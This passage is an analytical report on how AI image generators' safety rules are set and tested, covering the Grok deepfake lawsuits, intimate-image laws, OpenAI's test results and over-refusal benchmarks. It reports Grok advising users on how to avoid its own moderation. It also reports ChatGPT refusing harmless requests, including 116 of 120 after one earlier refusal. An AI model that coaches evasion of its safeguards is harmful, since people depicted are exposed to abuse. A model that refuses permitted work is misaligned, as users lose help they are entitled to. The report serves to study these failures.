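Both rely on consumer protection law and allege that Musk's companies misled people about the safeguards in Grok and on X. Virginia claims that the companies removed industry-standard protections to attract users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It cites instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and put few restrictions on sexual content. It also argues that X's statements in January were misleading because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. The state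 says that its investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent and that Grok itself advised users on how to avoid it.

Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. It alleges that the companies tested too little before release, filtered prompts and images poorly, and failed to monitor how users were getting around the rules. According to state figures reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly available on X at least a week after researchers identified them.

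Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from X and xAI to the US clearinghouse for such cases, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The state treats the increase as evidence of poor safeguards, and the timing fits. But companies file these reports themselves, so the rise could also mean that they were looking harder. Oregon's more damaging claim is that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports since 2025 were initially actionable, because a report without enough information does little to help a child.

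The states' choice of law may seem odd, since the worst harm was not to misled customers. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* presents the case as one for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". But a woman who had no account and had been promised nothing could also find herself undressed in a picture on X.

But the approach has a legal advantage. A US law known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for content their users create. Lawyers can dispute whether Grok's pictures come from the user or the company, but a company's statements about its safeguards are plainly its own. A company could avoid this kind of lawsuit by promising less, but Oregon's claim about unconscionable practices would still apply even if the company had promised nothing. That makes Oregon's claim the more important of the two arguments for future products.

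Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each willful violation, while Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The total would depend on what a court counts as a violation. Both states also want court orders to stop the alleged practices. These could matter more than the money, because a judge who ordered specific safeguards would be setting part of Grok's behavior. A general order not to mislead consumers would leave xAI's engineers much more freedom.

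### Laws on intimate images and undressing tools

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The Act leaves companies much freedom over what their models generate. It deals with publication, so it doesn't directly stop a chatbot from making a picture for one user in private. It also covers only "intimate" pictures, which generally means nude or sexually explicit ones, so it leaves out many of the bikini pictures in the Grok scandal. And the 48-hour rule helps only after someone has found the picture and asked for its removal. Separate, much stricter laws cover sexual images of children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a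 researcher at Stanford, told Nolan that these posed the biggest potential liability for xAI.

British law goes further. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was a crime before the scandal, and Parliament had passed a law in 2025 against creating or requesting one. That offense took effect in February 2026. The law can also treat a body covered only by underwear as exposed, so it applies to pictures that the American Act probably misses, although swimwear is less certain. X also has duties under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaching them.

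The European Union regulates X and Grok under different laws. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and it allows fines of up to 6 percent of annual revenue. On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. But AI Forensics noted that month that the Act did not cover Grok's separate app and website. X's January limits also left out the app and website. The gap in the Act gave the company little legal incentive to restrict them, but X may have chosen its limits for another reason, since Grok's public replies were causing most of the outrage.

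The EU's AI Act covers Grok as a model. At the time of the scandal, AI Forensics described the law as requiring AI images to carry a machine-readable mark but not governing what a general model produced. A mark can help a platform identify a fake nude, but it doesn't make the picture less humiliating. xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code, which committed it to identifying risks from child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

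EU countries have until June 2027 to apply a directive that makes it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and spread them to the public without consent. AI Forensics objects to the requirement that the images reach many people. A man who sends a fake nude only to a woman's employer may do her more harm than one who posts it to an account nobody looks at.

In January 2026, the British government also said it would outlaw tools for "nudification", or digital undressing. Such a ban is simple to apply to an app that does nothing else, but harder to apply to a general image editor like Grok, because the ability to change a person's clothes also lets a shopper see how a coat would look. For general editors, lawmakers have to either specify which safeguards are good enough or let the company decide and hold it responsible when its safeguards fail.

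## Do the systems do what the published rules say?

The systems only partly follow the published rules. In OpenAI's own tests, few of the images its policy prohibits reach users, even when people try hard to get them. But its systems also refuse requests the policy allows, and the company no longer publishes how often. Outside researchers have found much higher rates of both kinds of failure.

A company's own tests and outside researchers' tests can give different results without either being wrong. The company tests whether the system follows the company's rules, while outside researchers usually test whether its output is harmful by their own definition, which the company may not share.

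### OpenAI's tests in March 2025

In the March 2025 tests, OpenAI found that adding refusals by the chat model to the existing filters stopped more violations but also blocked more allowed requests. The table shows how many of each to expect from 1,000 violating requests and 1,000 allowed ones. On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model refused about five more allowed requests for every extra violation it stopped.

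| Test | Extra violations stopped, per 1,000 violating requests | Extra refusals, per 1,000 allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all subjects | 16 | 85 |
| Outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful images | 38 | 122 |
| Outside testers, erotic images | 8 | 28 |
| Attacks generated by software | 6 | 69 |
| Prompts resembling real use | 3 | 3 |

The gain and loss in the last row are about equal as percentages, but allowed requests greatly outnumber violations in ordinary use. If one request in 100 broke the policy, then out of a million requests the chat model would stop 30 more violations and wrongly refuse about 2,970 more allowed requests. The real number of wrongful refusals is probably lower, because OpenAI took these prompts from sensitive subjects, while many ordinary requests are for harmless images such as birthday cards.

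Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. The erotic test had 364 examples, so its gain in safety amounts to about three images. OpenAI also reports that the system avoided violations 99.9 percent of the time on 25 examples about illicit activities, which is impossible if each example passed or failed once. The company presumably averaged several runs.

### The system cards of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts meant to produce prohibited images. In standard mode, the model made 3,112 images, and an automated grader found that 685 broke the policy. The safeguards caught 658 of those and missed 27, or 0.9 percent of all the images. In thinking mode, they missed 58 violations among 6,944 images, or 0.8 percent.

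The two modes reached similar results in different ways. Thinking mode made only 464 prohibited images, despite producing more than twice as many images overall as standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into a safe picture. But the safeguards missed 12.5 percent of those 464, compared with 3.9 percent of the prohibited images in standard mode. The prohibited images that remained after the model's reasoning may have been subtler and therefore harder to catch.

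In September, OpenAI tested the two models behind Images 2.5. One of them let through a prohibited image for 1.09 percent of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the new model is safer. Results for individual subjects are even weaker evidence. For extremism, the failure rate fell from 2.56 percent to zero, but the published percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement was one image.

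The failure rates of 2.9 percent in 2025 and about 1 percent in 2026 are not directly comparable. The 2025 figure came from attacks by outside testers, while the 2026 figure came from prompts OpenAI designed to produce prohibited images. OpenAI had also changed how it judged violations, putting more weight on the risk of actual harm. Even for the same product, Images 2.0, OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.87 percent in April and 1.64 percent in September. OpenAI may have adjusted the product, but a harder set of prompts or a stricter grader could also explain the increase.

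A more basic limitation of the 2026 tests is that every prompt was meant to produce a prohibited image, so blocking it always counted as a success. A system that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. *UniSAFE* (2026), an academic safety benchmark, found that GPT-5 had more harmless results than Google's Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals.

OpenAI came closest to reporting over-refusal in 2026, when it tested its monitor for biological risks on 772 images. It said the monitor's precision, meaning the share of flagged images that were violations, was comparable to that of its text systems, but it gave no figure for either.

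The 2026 cards also contain no test results for two rules that matter to outsiders, the refusal to imitate living artists and the opt-out for public figures. OpenAI hadn't reported tests of them in 2025 either, though it did at least describe both rules. It could test them fairly easily by requesting pictures in the styles of a few hundred living illustrators and pictures of everyone on the opt-out list, then publishing how many requests it refused. Without such figures, a senator who has opted out can't know whether the opt-out works half the time or nearly always.

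### How often do generators refuse harmless requests?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to measure over-refusal directly in *OVERT*. They used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one about a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They tested most systems on 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. For DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, they used smaller samples, which they had to check by hand.

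| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, from Black Forest Labs | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Across subjects and systems, safer handling of harmful prompts generally came with more refusals of harmless ones. But companies can change this tradeoff. Through the API, DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX. In ChatGPT, the same model refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as it did through the API. The researchers suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters in ChatGPT because it has a broader audience.

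Some refusals were hard to defend under any policy. On prompts about crime, both FLUX and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless versions more often than harmful ones. In one pair, a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes led to a refusal, but a prompt for a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same thing did not.

These rates greatly overstate how often ordinary users were refused, because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to reject. They also used their own standard for what was harmless. OpenAI was still blocking all public figures in DALL·E 3, for example, so some of the refusals they counted as errors may have followed its rules.

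Later studies suggest that OpenAI's newer models refuse less, as the company intended. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals were of political prompts, especially those about non-Western countries. The newer GPT-Image refused no more than 20 percent of prompts in any category, and its refusals were spread more evenly across subjects such as policing, immigration and politics. Research by The Future of Free Speech had found by April 2025 that some chatbots were also refusing less.

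Google's record is less consistent. Imagen 3 produced an image for every prompt in that study, but *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of 5,493 requests, including 44.0 percent of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3 percent. None of the four failed prompts that the researchers published contains a slur, sex or violence. Google apologized in 2024 because Gemini refused harmless prompts about people, so this looks like the same problem two and a half years later.

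Some of the failures may have been due to unclear prompts rather than refusals. "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" names a topic but doesn't describe a picture, and Nano Banana 2 sometimes answered such prompts in text. Still, GPT Image 2 produced images for nearly all of them.

Counting refusals also misses cases where the system returns the wrong picture. Google and OpenAI have both said that users who specify a person's race or sex should get what they asked for. Dai and colleagues tested this on two other models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. When they asked Qwen-Image for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man in every image they sampled. Where its stereotyped default was strongest, Qwen-Image followed 97 percent of requests that matched the stereotype and 54 percent of those that contradicted it. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap.

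### Editing uploaded pictures

An editing system has to judge both the picture and the instruction. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 images with nine instructions each and tested all 5,940 combinations on four systems, including older image models from Google and OpenAI.

Those two systems blocked edits with harmful instructions far more often than neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Google's blocked 87.1 percent of edits with a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's blocked 81.6 percent. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, they blocked 24.2 and 22.4 percent. It is debatable whether they should block such edits, since brightening a violent photograph may not do any new harm.

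Refusals of edits that would make a picture safer are harder to justify. Both systems blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or otherwise tone down an unsafe image. A newspaper editor trying to hide a victim's face before publishing a photograph could therefore get a refusal meant for someone who wants to make the picture worse. On ordinary photographs, Google's system blocked only 3.6 percent of harmless edits and OpenAI's only 0.7 percent.

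Yang and colleagues also compared behavior with written policy. By their reading, OpenAI's policy explicitly restricts political content and Google's doesn't address it. But OpenAI's system allowed 70.4 percent of edits to political images they labeled unsafe, while Google's allowed 34.8 percent. The researchers took their definition of "political" from OpenAI's 2022 policy, which covered politicians and protests in general, so many of the edits that OpenAI's system allowed probably broke no rule still in force. Google's strictness is harder to explain from its published policy.

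### Harmful pictures that look harmless

OpenAI's low failure rates in 2026 partly depend on which harms it tested. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 requests for pictures that are dangerous because of how people can use them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. One example was a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicine. The generators refused an average of 2.45 percent of the requests.

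GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.4 percent, but the pictures it did make were the most useful for the harmful purpose. This makes sense because it also followed the prompts most closely, and a forged record with garbled text wouldn't fool many people. AI judges scored the pictures, and human raters largely agreed with them on a sample of 300.

This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the two tests used different prompts and standards. Instructions for theft or weapons would plainly break OpenAI's rules, while a poster with bad medical advice might not. But OpenAI's own tests in September also found that its new models failed most often on prompts about wrongdoing, and one let through a prohibited image 2.9 percent of the time. In April, a bioweapons expert found that a few of Images 2.0's pictures were accurate enough to potentially help a novice, and OpenAI added a special policy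 on biological risks.

Better detection might help. Existing safety detectors caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of the harmful images Zhu and colleagues tested them on. The researchers' best method, which checks separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual support for it, caught 90.8 percent and flagged none of 200 harmless controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, enough to wrongly flag millions of images a week on a service that makes billions.

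Campaign groups' tests also vary in how well they measure compliance. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got Midjourney to produce election disinformation, which clearly shows that a rule didn't work. NewsGuard got false election images from OpenAI's generator, but OpenAI's policy may have allowed some of them.

### Characters, celebrities and artists

In March 2026, researchers at Sony's AI division tested 14 image models with 1,809 prompts about celebrities, logos and fictional characters. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports that three downloadable models refused none of the prompts, Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1 percent, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 16 percent, and one Amazon model refused about half. Sony owns characters itself, so it has an interest in the results.

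GPT Image 1's refusals roughly fit OpenAI's stated rules. It refused 37 to 40 percent of longer descriptions and keyword lists for superheroes and villains, even though the prompts didn't name them. It refused only 2 to 7 percent of descriptions of unnamed celebrities, as expected after OpenAI stopped blocking public figures. But the celebrity descriptions were often too vague to give the model a reason to refuse. "Tall and lean" with dark hair, for example, could describe thousands of men besides Daniel Craig.

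Every model still produced recognizable characters, people or logos for more than 10 percent of the prompts. Prompts that named the subject did so about 50 percent of the time, compared with 27 or 28 percent for prompts that only described it. These figures are approximate, because the software that identified the subjects was right only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers checked it. They also don't measure how often the companies broke their own rules, since a company may allow pictures of celebrities or logos.

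There is much less evidence about artists' styles. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists' experiences with image generators, compared the words in prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted and rejected. Prompts that mentioned Studio Ghibli were more likely to pass, while those that named Junji Ito, a living artist, were more likely to fail. This fits OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists. But Ito draws horror comics, so a filter for gore could have produced the same pattern.

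The study also linked "officer" with accepted prompts and "cop" with rejected ones. Probably no one wrote a policy that allows pictures of an officer but prohibits pictures of a cop. The difference may come from the rest of the prompts, since people who write "cop" may criticize the police more often, but that wouldn't make the refusals much easier to defend.

### When one refusal leads to another

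Most of these tests send one request at a time, but people use ChatGPT in conversations, where an earlier request can affect a later one. For *The Violation State* (2026), DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, which it refused to do. He then asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the original, and ChatGPT refused that too, although it had sometimes suggested this alternative itself.

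After that, he asked for four harmless pictures, including a modern kitchen and a coffee cup on a table. Across 30 such conversations, ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 requests. In ten conversations without the watermark request, it refused none of 40. It still wrote computer code in every conversation, so the problem affected only images. In 13 of the 30 conversations, it gave the earlier exchange as the reason for refusing and acknowledged that the new request was harmless.

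One person ran this test on one product on a single day in November 2025, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. But the difference is far too large to be chance. It also affects how to read OpenAI's published scores, because a system could do well on separate prompts and still refuse to draw a coffee cup for someone whose previous request it had rejected.

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. The paper describes the prompt as harmless, and it is hard to see which rule it broke. Users' complaints can reveal errors of this kind that no benchmark covers.

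Other complaints are about conflicts between OpenAI's own documents, as with erotica for adults. One user asked ChatGPT about the future of the rule on erotica, then started the forum thread *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. ChatGPT had replied that it would never allow explicit content again, although Altman had just promised the opposite. So far, ChatGPT's answer has been more accurate than Altman's promise.

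### Outside audits

Academic researchers can count refusals, but they usually can't find out which safeguard caused one or how a company interprets its rules. An auditor with internal access could check both. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that X and xAI committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits after Canada's privacy commissioner ruled against them in June 2026 over Grok's sexualized deepfakes. The commissioner reserved judgment on whether these measures would work. An audit limited to deepfakes wouldn't measure how often Grok refuses harmless requests, so it could repeat the main omission in OpenAI's 2026 system cards.

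## Who decides, and do the stated reasons explain the changes?

OpenAI has explained in some detail how it chooses its rules. Google has explained little, and xAI and Midjourney almost nothing. The main evidence of how these three companies choose theirs is what they changed, when they did it, and what their executives said about it.

### Who approves a change?

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change to it, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications have given input. OpenAI wrote that "real consensus is often possible" once people put the tradeoffs in writing. It didn't name the approvers or explain who decides when they disagree, for example when safety staff want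 to block a kind of picture that product staff want to allow.

This group probably has less say over images than its size suggests. OpenAI described much of the writing as "translation" of work its teams had already done on behavior, safety and policy, so a sentence in the Spec may record a choice those teams made. The Spec also doesn't cover the filters that block many images. Altman himself announced two of the biggest policy changes of 2025, giving studios more control over their characters in Sora and allowing erotica for adults. The erotica announcement surprised OpenAI's own employees.

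OpenAI gives three goals for the Spec: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain its "license to operate". The last presumably means staying acceptable to governments and the public, so OpenAI's own principles treat outside pressure as a legitimate reason for a rule. If OpenAI loosened its rules to get along with the Trump administration, as a critic might suspect, that may have been consistent with those principles.

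Google has disclosed much less than OpenAI. In his apology for Gemini's pictures of people, Raghavan explained what "we" had tuned and how it went wrong, but not who chose the tuning or approved the launch. Pichai promised a better launch process, but Google has not published an account of that process comparable to OpenAI's.

xAI and Midjourney have published nothing comparable about who approves their image rules. They tied for last place, with 14 points out of 100, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how open AI developers are. The average was 40, and IBM scored 95. The index covers transparency in general, so it doesn't measure how a company sets its image rules, but the low scores fit.

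Most of what the public knows about these two companies comes from their leaders' posts. Holz explained Midjourney's bans on Xi, Biden and Trump to users on Discord, and Musk announced on X how much nudity Grok should allow. In early January 2026, while users were making Grok undress strangers, xAI had still made no official statement, and Musk joked that it was "way funnier" than the trends other chatbots had started, according to Futurism's *We All Hate This*. When one person makes the rules in public, people know who is responsible, but outsiders still can't tell whether anyone at the company could have overruled him.

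### Eleven changes compared

The table counts days from the event named in the third column. That event is sometimes a complaint and sometimes a product launch, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Company's reason | Event just before | Days between | Who gained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI loosens its filter for adult content (December 2022) | The filter removed harmless pictures of people | Users complain about version 2.0 | 13 from release | Users |
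| OpenAI refuses living artists' styles (October 2023) | Concern in the creative community | Illustrators complain about imitation in 2022 | About a year | OpenAI, on artists' behalf |
| Google stops Gemini drawing people (February 2024) | Inaccurate and offensive pictures | Users post historically false pictures | About 21 from launch | Google |
| Midjourney blocks Biden and Trump (March 2024) | Better to pull back during an election | The US election campaign | No single event | Midjourney |
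| OpenAI allows adult public figures (March 2025) | Creative freedom, including satire and education | OpenAI revises the Model Spec | 41 | Users, and public figures who opt out |
| OpenAI promises studios control of characters in Sora (October 2025) | Feedback and experience after launch | Characters fill the new app | 3 from launch | Rights holders |
| OpenAI blocks Sora videos of King (October 2025) | Families should have the final say | King's estate complains | About two weeks from launch | Estates |
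| Altman announces erotica for adults (October 2025) | Treat adults like adults | Reports of less time spent on ChatGPT | Unclear | Users, had it launched |
| X limits Grok's pictures of real people (January 14, 2026) | Local law, for one of two limits | California opens an investigation | 0, or 14 from the surge in requests | People depicted, in part |
| OpenAI shelves erotica (March 2026) | More research needed | All eight advisers oppose the plan | About two months | OpenAI |
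| OpenAI adds a policy on biological risks in images (April 2026) | Some pictures might help a novice | An expert tests the model | Not public | OpenAI |

### Which explanation fits best?

A company that weighed harm carefully would sometimes act when nobody outside had complained. OpenAI's policy on biological risks is the best example, since it followed an expert's test rather than a scandal, a lawsuit or a competitor's decision. X's decision to geoblock some of Grok's pictures is hard to explain this way, because the harm to the woman depicted doesn't depend on the user's country.

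Respect for user freedom best explains why OpenAI began to allow images of public figures. The company had adopted that principle in the Model Spec 41 days earlier. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang quoted her colleague Jason Kwon, who compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that never leaves the harbor. But user freedom can't explain why OpenAI shelved erotica. OpenAI still professed the principle when it postponed the feature, and adults had as strong a claim to read erotica in March 2026 as in the previous October.

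Competition fits the announcement of erotica better. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Altman made the announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had a reason to offer something new. Axios also linked the retreat to competition with Anthropic for business customers, who don't need erotic chat. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI may have changed its mind about which customers it wanted. But timing alone is weak evidence for competition as the cause if competition can explain both a decision and its reversal. Competition also doesn't explain why Google stopped Gemini from drawing people for six months while other companies' tools still did.

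Legal exposure is easiest to see in Grok's January limits, because X explicitly tied one of them to places where the pictures were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that regulators had not previously held social networks responsible for their users' unlawful posts, but that these pictures came from a tool on the network itself.

Commercial and legal risks also help explain why OpenAI shelved erotica. The Next Web reported that OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The company had listed them among its top business risks in a document for investors that same week. Neither kind of risk explains why OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw public figures, since a company that only wanted to avoid these risks would have kept the block. Commercial risk could explain the change if it included the risk of an unfriendly government,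 but a definition that broad would fit almost any change.

Public outcry best explains Google's pause, which came within days of the pictures spreading and without a court order. It doesn't explain why OpenAI took about a year to answer illustrators but only three days to answer studios. Copyright law probably explains much of that gap, because it gives studios a much stronger case. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since the illustrators' early complaints were mostly about Stable Diffusion and OpenAI may have been waiting for its next model.

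Outcry and legal exposure together explain most of the sudden restrictions, while user freedom and competition better explain the decisions to allow more. The explanation that companies weighed harm is the hardest to test, because people usually complain about things that hurt someone. Governments around the world were already objecting to Grok's images when xAI limited Grok to paying subscribers on January 9. Chan (2026) had reported the objections three days earlier in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. The pictures were harmful, unpopular and in some countries illegal, and any one of these could have been reason enough for the restriction.

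### What the timing can't settle

Some event always comes just before a change, and the choice of which one to list affects what the motive appears to be. For OpenAI's decision on public figures, the table lists the revised Model Spec, which makes the change look principled. Listing Trump's return to office or the launch of Grok's image generator instead would make it look political or commercial.

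The choice of changes is biased too. Most of the eleven are in the table because journalists wrote about them, and journalists write about scandals. If a company fixed a bad rule after a quiet internal review, nobody outside would have reason to include it, so the table probably exaggerates the effect of public outcry.

A reason can also be both sincere and convenient. Altman may believe that adults should be able to read erotica and also have hoped that allowing it would bring people back to ChatGPT. The better test is whether a company keeps to a principle when doing so has drawbacks. OpenAI has not done this well so far with its principle about adults. It has done better with its principle about children, accepting that parents would be unable to edit harmless family photographs.

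Many changes can't be dated from an announcement because the company never made one. An engineer can make a classifier stricter in an afternoon, and users will notice only that some prompts have stopped working. Outsiders can detect some of these changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that does this for more than 400 social issues and found that it could detect unannounced policy changes. They tested OpenAI's and DeepSeek's text systems. An image version would be more expensive to run, because a person or software would have to check the images, but it would be the best way to fill the gaps in the table.

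### Asking the public

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published long before most of these changes, OpenAI promised better defaults, more customization for users and more public input. It wrote that many decisions about defaults and hard limits should be made collectively.

OpenAI reported its main attempt at this in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on contested subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The first two are also among the most disputed subjects for images.

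The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI acknowledged that its ranking model had previously been trained on human preference data, which probably affected its interpretation of the Spec. The company also chose the prompts and included only people who could read English. Participants judged written answers, so the study gives no direct evidence about images.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists erotica for adults and tailored political content among the proposals OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI had a fair objection to following the participants on erotica, because they had judged the answers without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. But Altman announced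 erotica for adults less than two months later. The survey seems unlikely to have decided either that promise or its withdrawal.

Such studies are still worth doing, particularly if companies publish the disagreements. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released *CoVal*, which gives participants' reasons for their choices as about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include Islamic context, so no single answer can satisfy both.

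The researchers also made a shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and warned that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Training a model on this version would favor the majority's preferences, which may be fine for the tone of an answer about economics but could be bad for people whose pictures the majority finds improper. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* argues that OpenAI's filters already enforced a conservative idea of safety on queer artists' depictions of bodies and sex. Its researchers would prefer moderation that supports consent.

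Opinion polls reach more people, including those who never use an image generator but may appear in its pictures. YouGov asked people in Britain and the United States what AI tools should be allowed to make. The American results are in its *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *AI Usage* (2026).

| Share saying AI tools should not be allowed to make this | Britain, January 2026 | US, January 2026 | US, April 2026 |
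|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images of public figures | 72% | 63% | 59% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults, such as in underwear or bikinis | 87% | 80% | 76% |
| "Undressed" images of children | 96% | 90% | 90% |

Most Americans therefore oppose generated images of public figures, which OpenAI has allowed in ChatGPT since March 2025. In January, 67 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats were against them. Men and women differed much more, with 27 percent of men and 10 percent of women in favor. The drop between January and April is small enough to be due to chance.

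The question about public figures covers very different pictures. Respondents had to choose from the same answers whether they imagined a fake photograph of a senator taking a bribe or one of the senator riding a dinosaur. Questions about consent get a clearer response. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 percent of Americans agreed that people should have protection against unauthorized use of their voice and likeness.

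A company that followed the polls would also block a lot of legal expression. The Future of Free Speech surveyed 33 countries and found that in each one, fewer than half of people supported letting AI make content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag, according to an article by the American free speech group FIRE. In the United States, 21.5 percent tolerated AI deepfakes of politicians, Reason reported from the same research. Satire is often unpopular, especially with supporters of its target, so a right to make it would protect little if it depended on majority support.

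What predicts these opinions also differs by country. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed about 1,800 people each in Germany and the United States. Experience with AI and attitudes to free speech predicted support for AI moderation more strongly among Germans than among Americans. A global average would hide such differences, and a company would still have to decide whether to use one rule everywhere or different rules in different countries.

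### Letting users set the limits

If people disagree about which pictures are acceptable, a company could let each person choose. An adult could switch on nudity or gore, and someone who dislikes jokes about religion could switch those off. OpenAI could then respect both the queer artist and the person who doesn't want to see her work, without deciding whose taste is better.

The idea works well when the user is the main person the picture affects, but it doesn't protect anyone else. The men who asked Grok to undress strangers would willingly have switched off a safety setting. Sora's characters feature, which gave the settings to the person in the picture, is a better model for controlling the use of someone's likeness, though it required people to join an app they might not want.

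The company would also still choose the default setting, and OpenAI acknowledged in its report on collective alignment that "the defaults of a model are powerful". For nudity, the company would have to guess which users are old enough to change the setting.

### Outside review

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to let outsiders overrule a technology company on content. It reviews posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the rules of image generators, but its cases on sexual deepfakes show how much change an outside board can bring about.

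The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) examined fake nude images of two women, one Indian and one American. Meta removed the American woman's image automatically because it had added the image to a database of banned pictures after media coverage. A user reported the Indian woman's image, but Meta closed the report after 48 hours without reviewing it and left the image up until the Board took the case. The Board worried that private people, who rarely get media coverage, would have to find and report every fake themselves. It recommended treating evidence that a sexual image was AI-generated as a sign that the person hadn't consented.

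In *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), Meta accepted only one of the Board's four recommendations in full, to replace "photoshop" in its rules with a broader term. It promised to assess the others. Its objection to replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" in the same rule was reasonable, because moderators could already remove derogatory sexual fakes without evidence about consent, and requiring such evidence would narrow the rule.

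A case of the kind the Board had predicted reached it in 2026. In September 2025, someone had posted a sexualized video on Instagram that was reportedly made with AI to impersonate a woman who wasn't a public figure. Meta's software flagged the video the next day, and two users reported it, but no human reviewed it. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts decided to leave the video up for adults, partly because the woman herself hadn't reported it. According to the friend who appealed, the woman had already closed her account.

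In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the post and repeated much of its advice from 2024, including the advice to replace "photoshop", which Meta had accepted in full almost two years earlier. The Board also proposed letting people name trusted friends who could report fakes for them. Meta agreed to remove the video, but in its response, also titled *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), it called the main recommendation, on signs of missing consent, not "operationally feasible". Meta thought its penalties would be too harsh for people who willingly share sexualized AI images of themselves. It was also unsure how to verify that a friend spoke for the person depicted.

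The Board could therefore get one video removed, about nine months after someone posted it, but couldn't make Meta change the rule. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025 and calls the Board an industry-leading model. That measure is generous, because a promise to assess feasibility is also a response. Still, the Board made Meta explain itself in public, and no one has been able to make Midjourney do the same.

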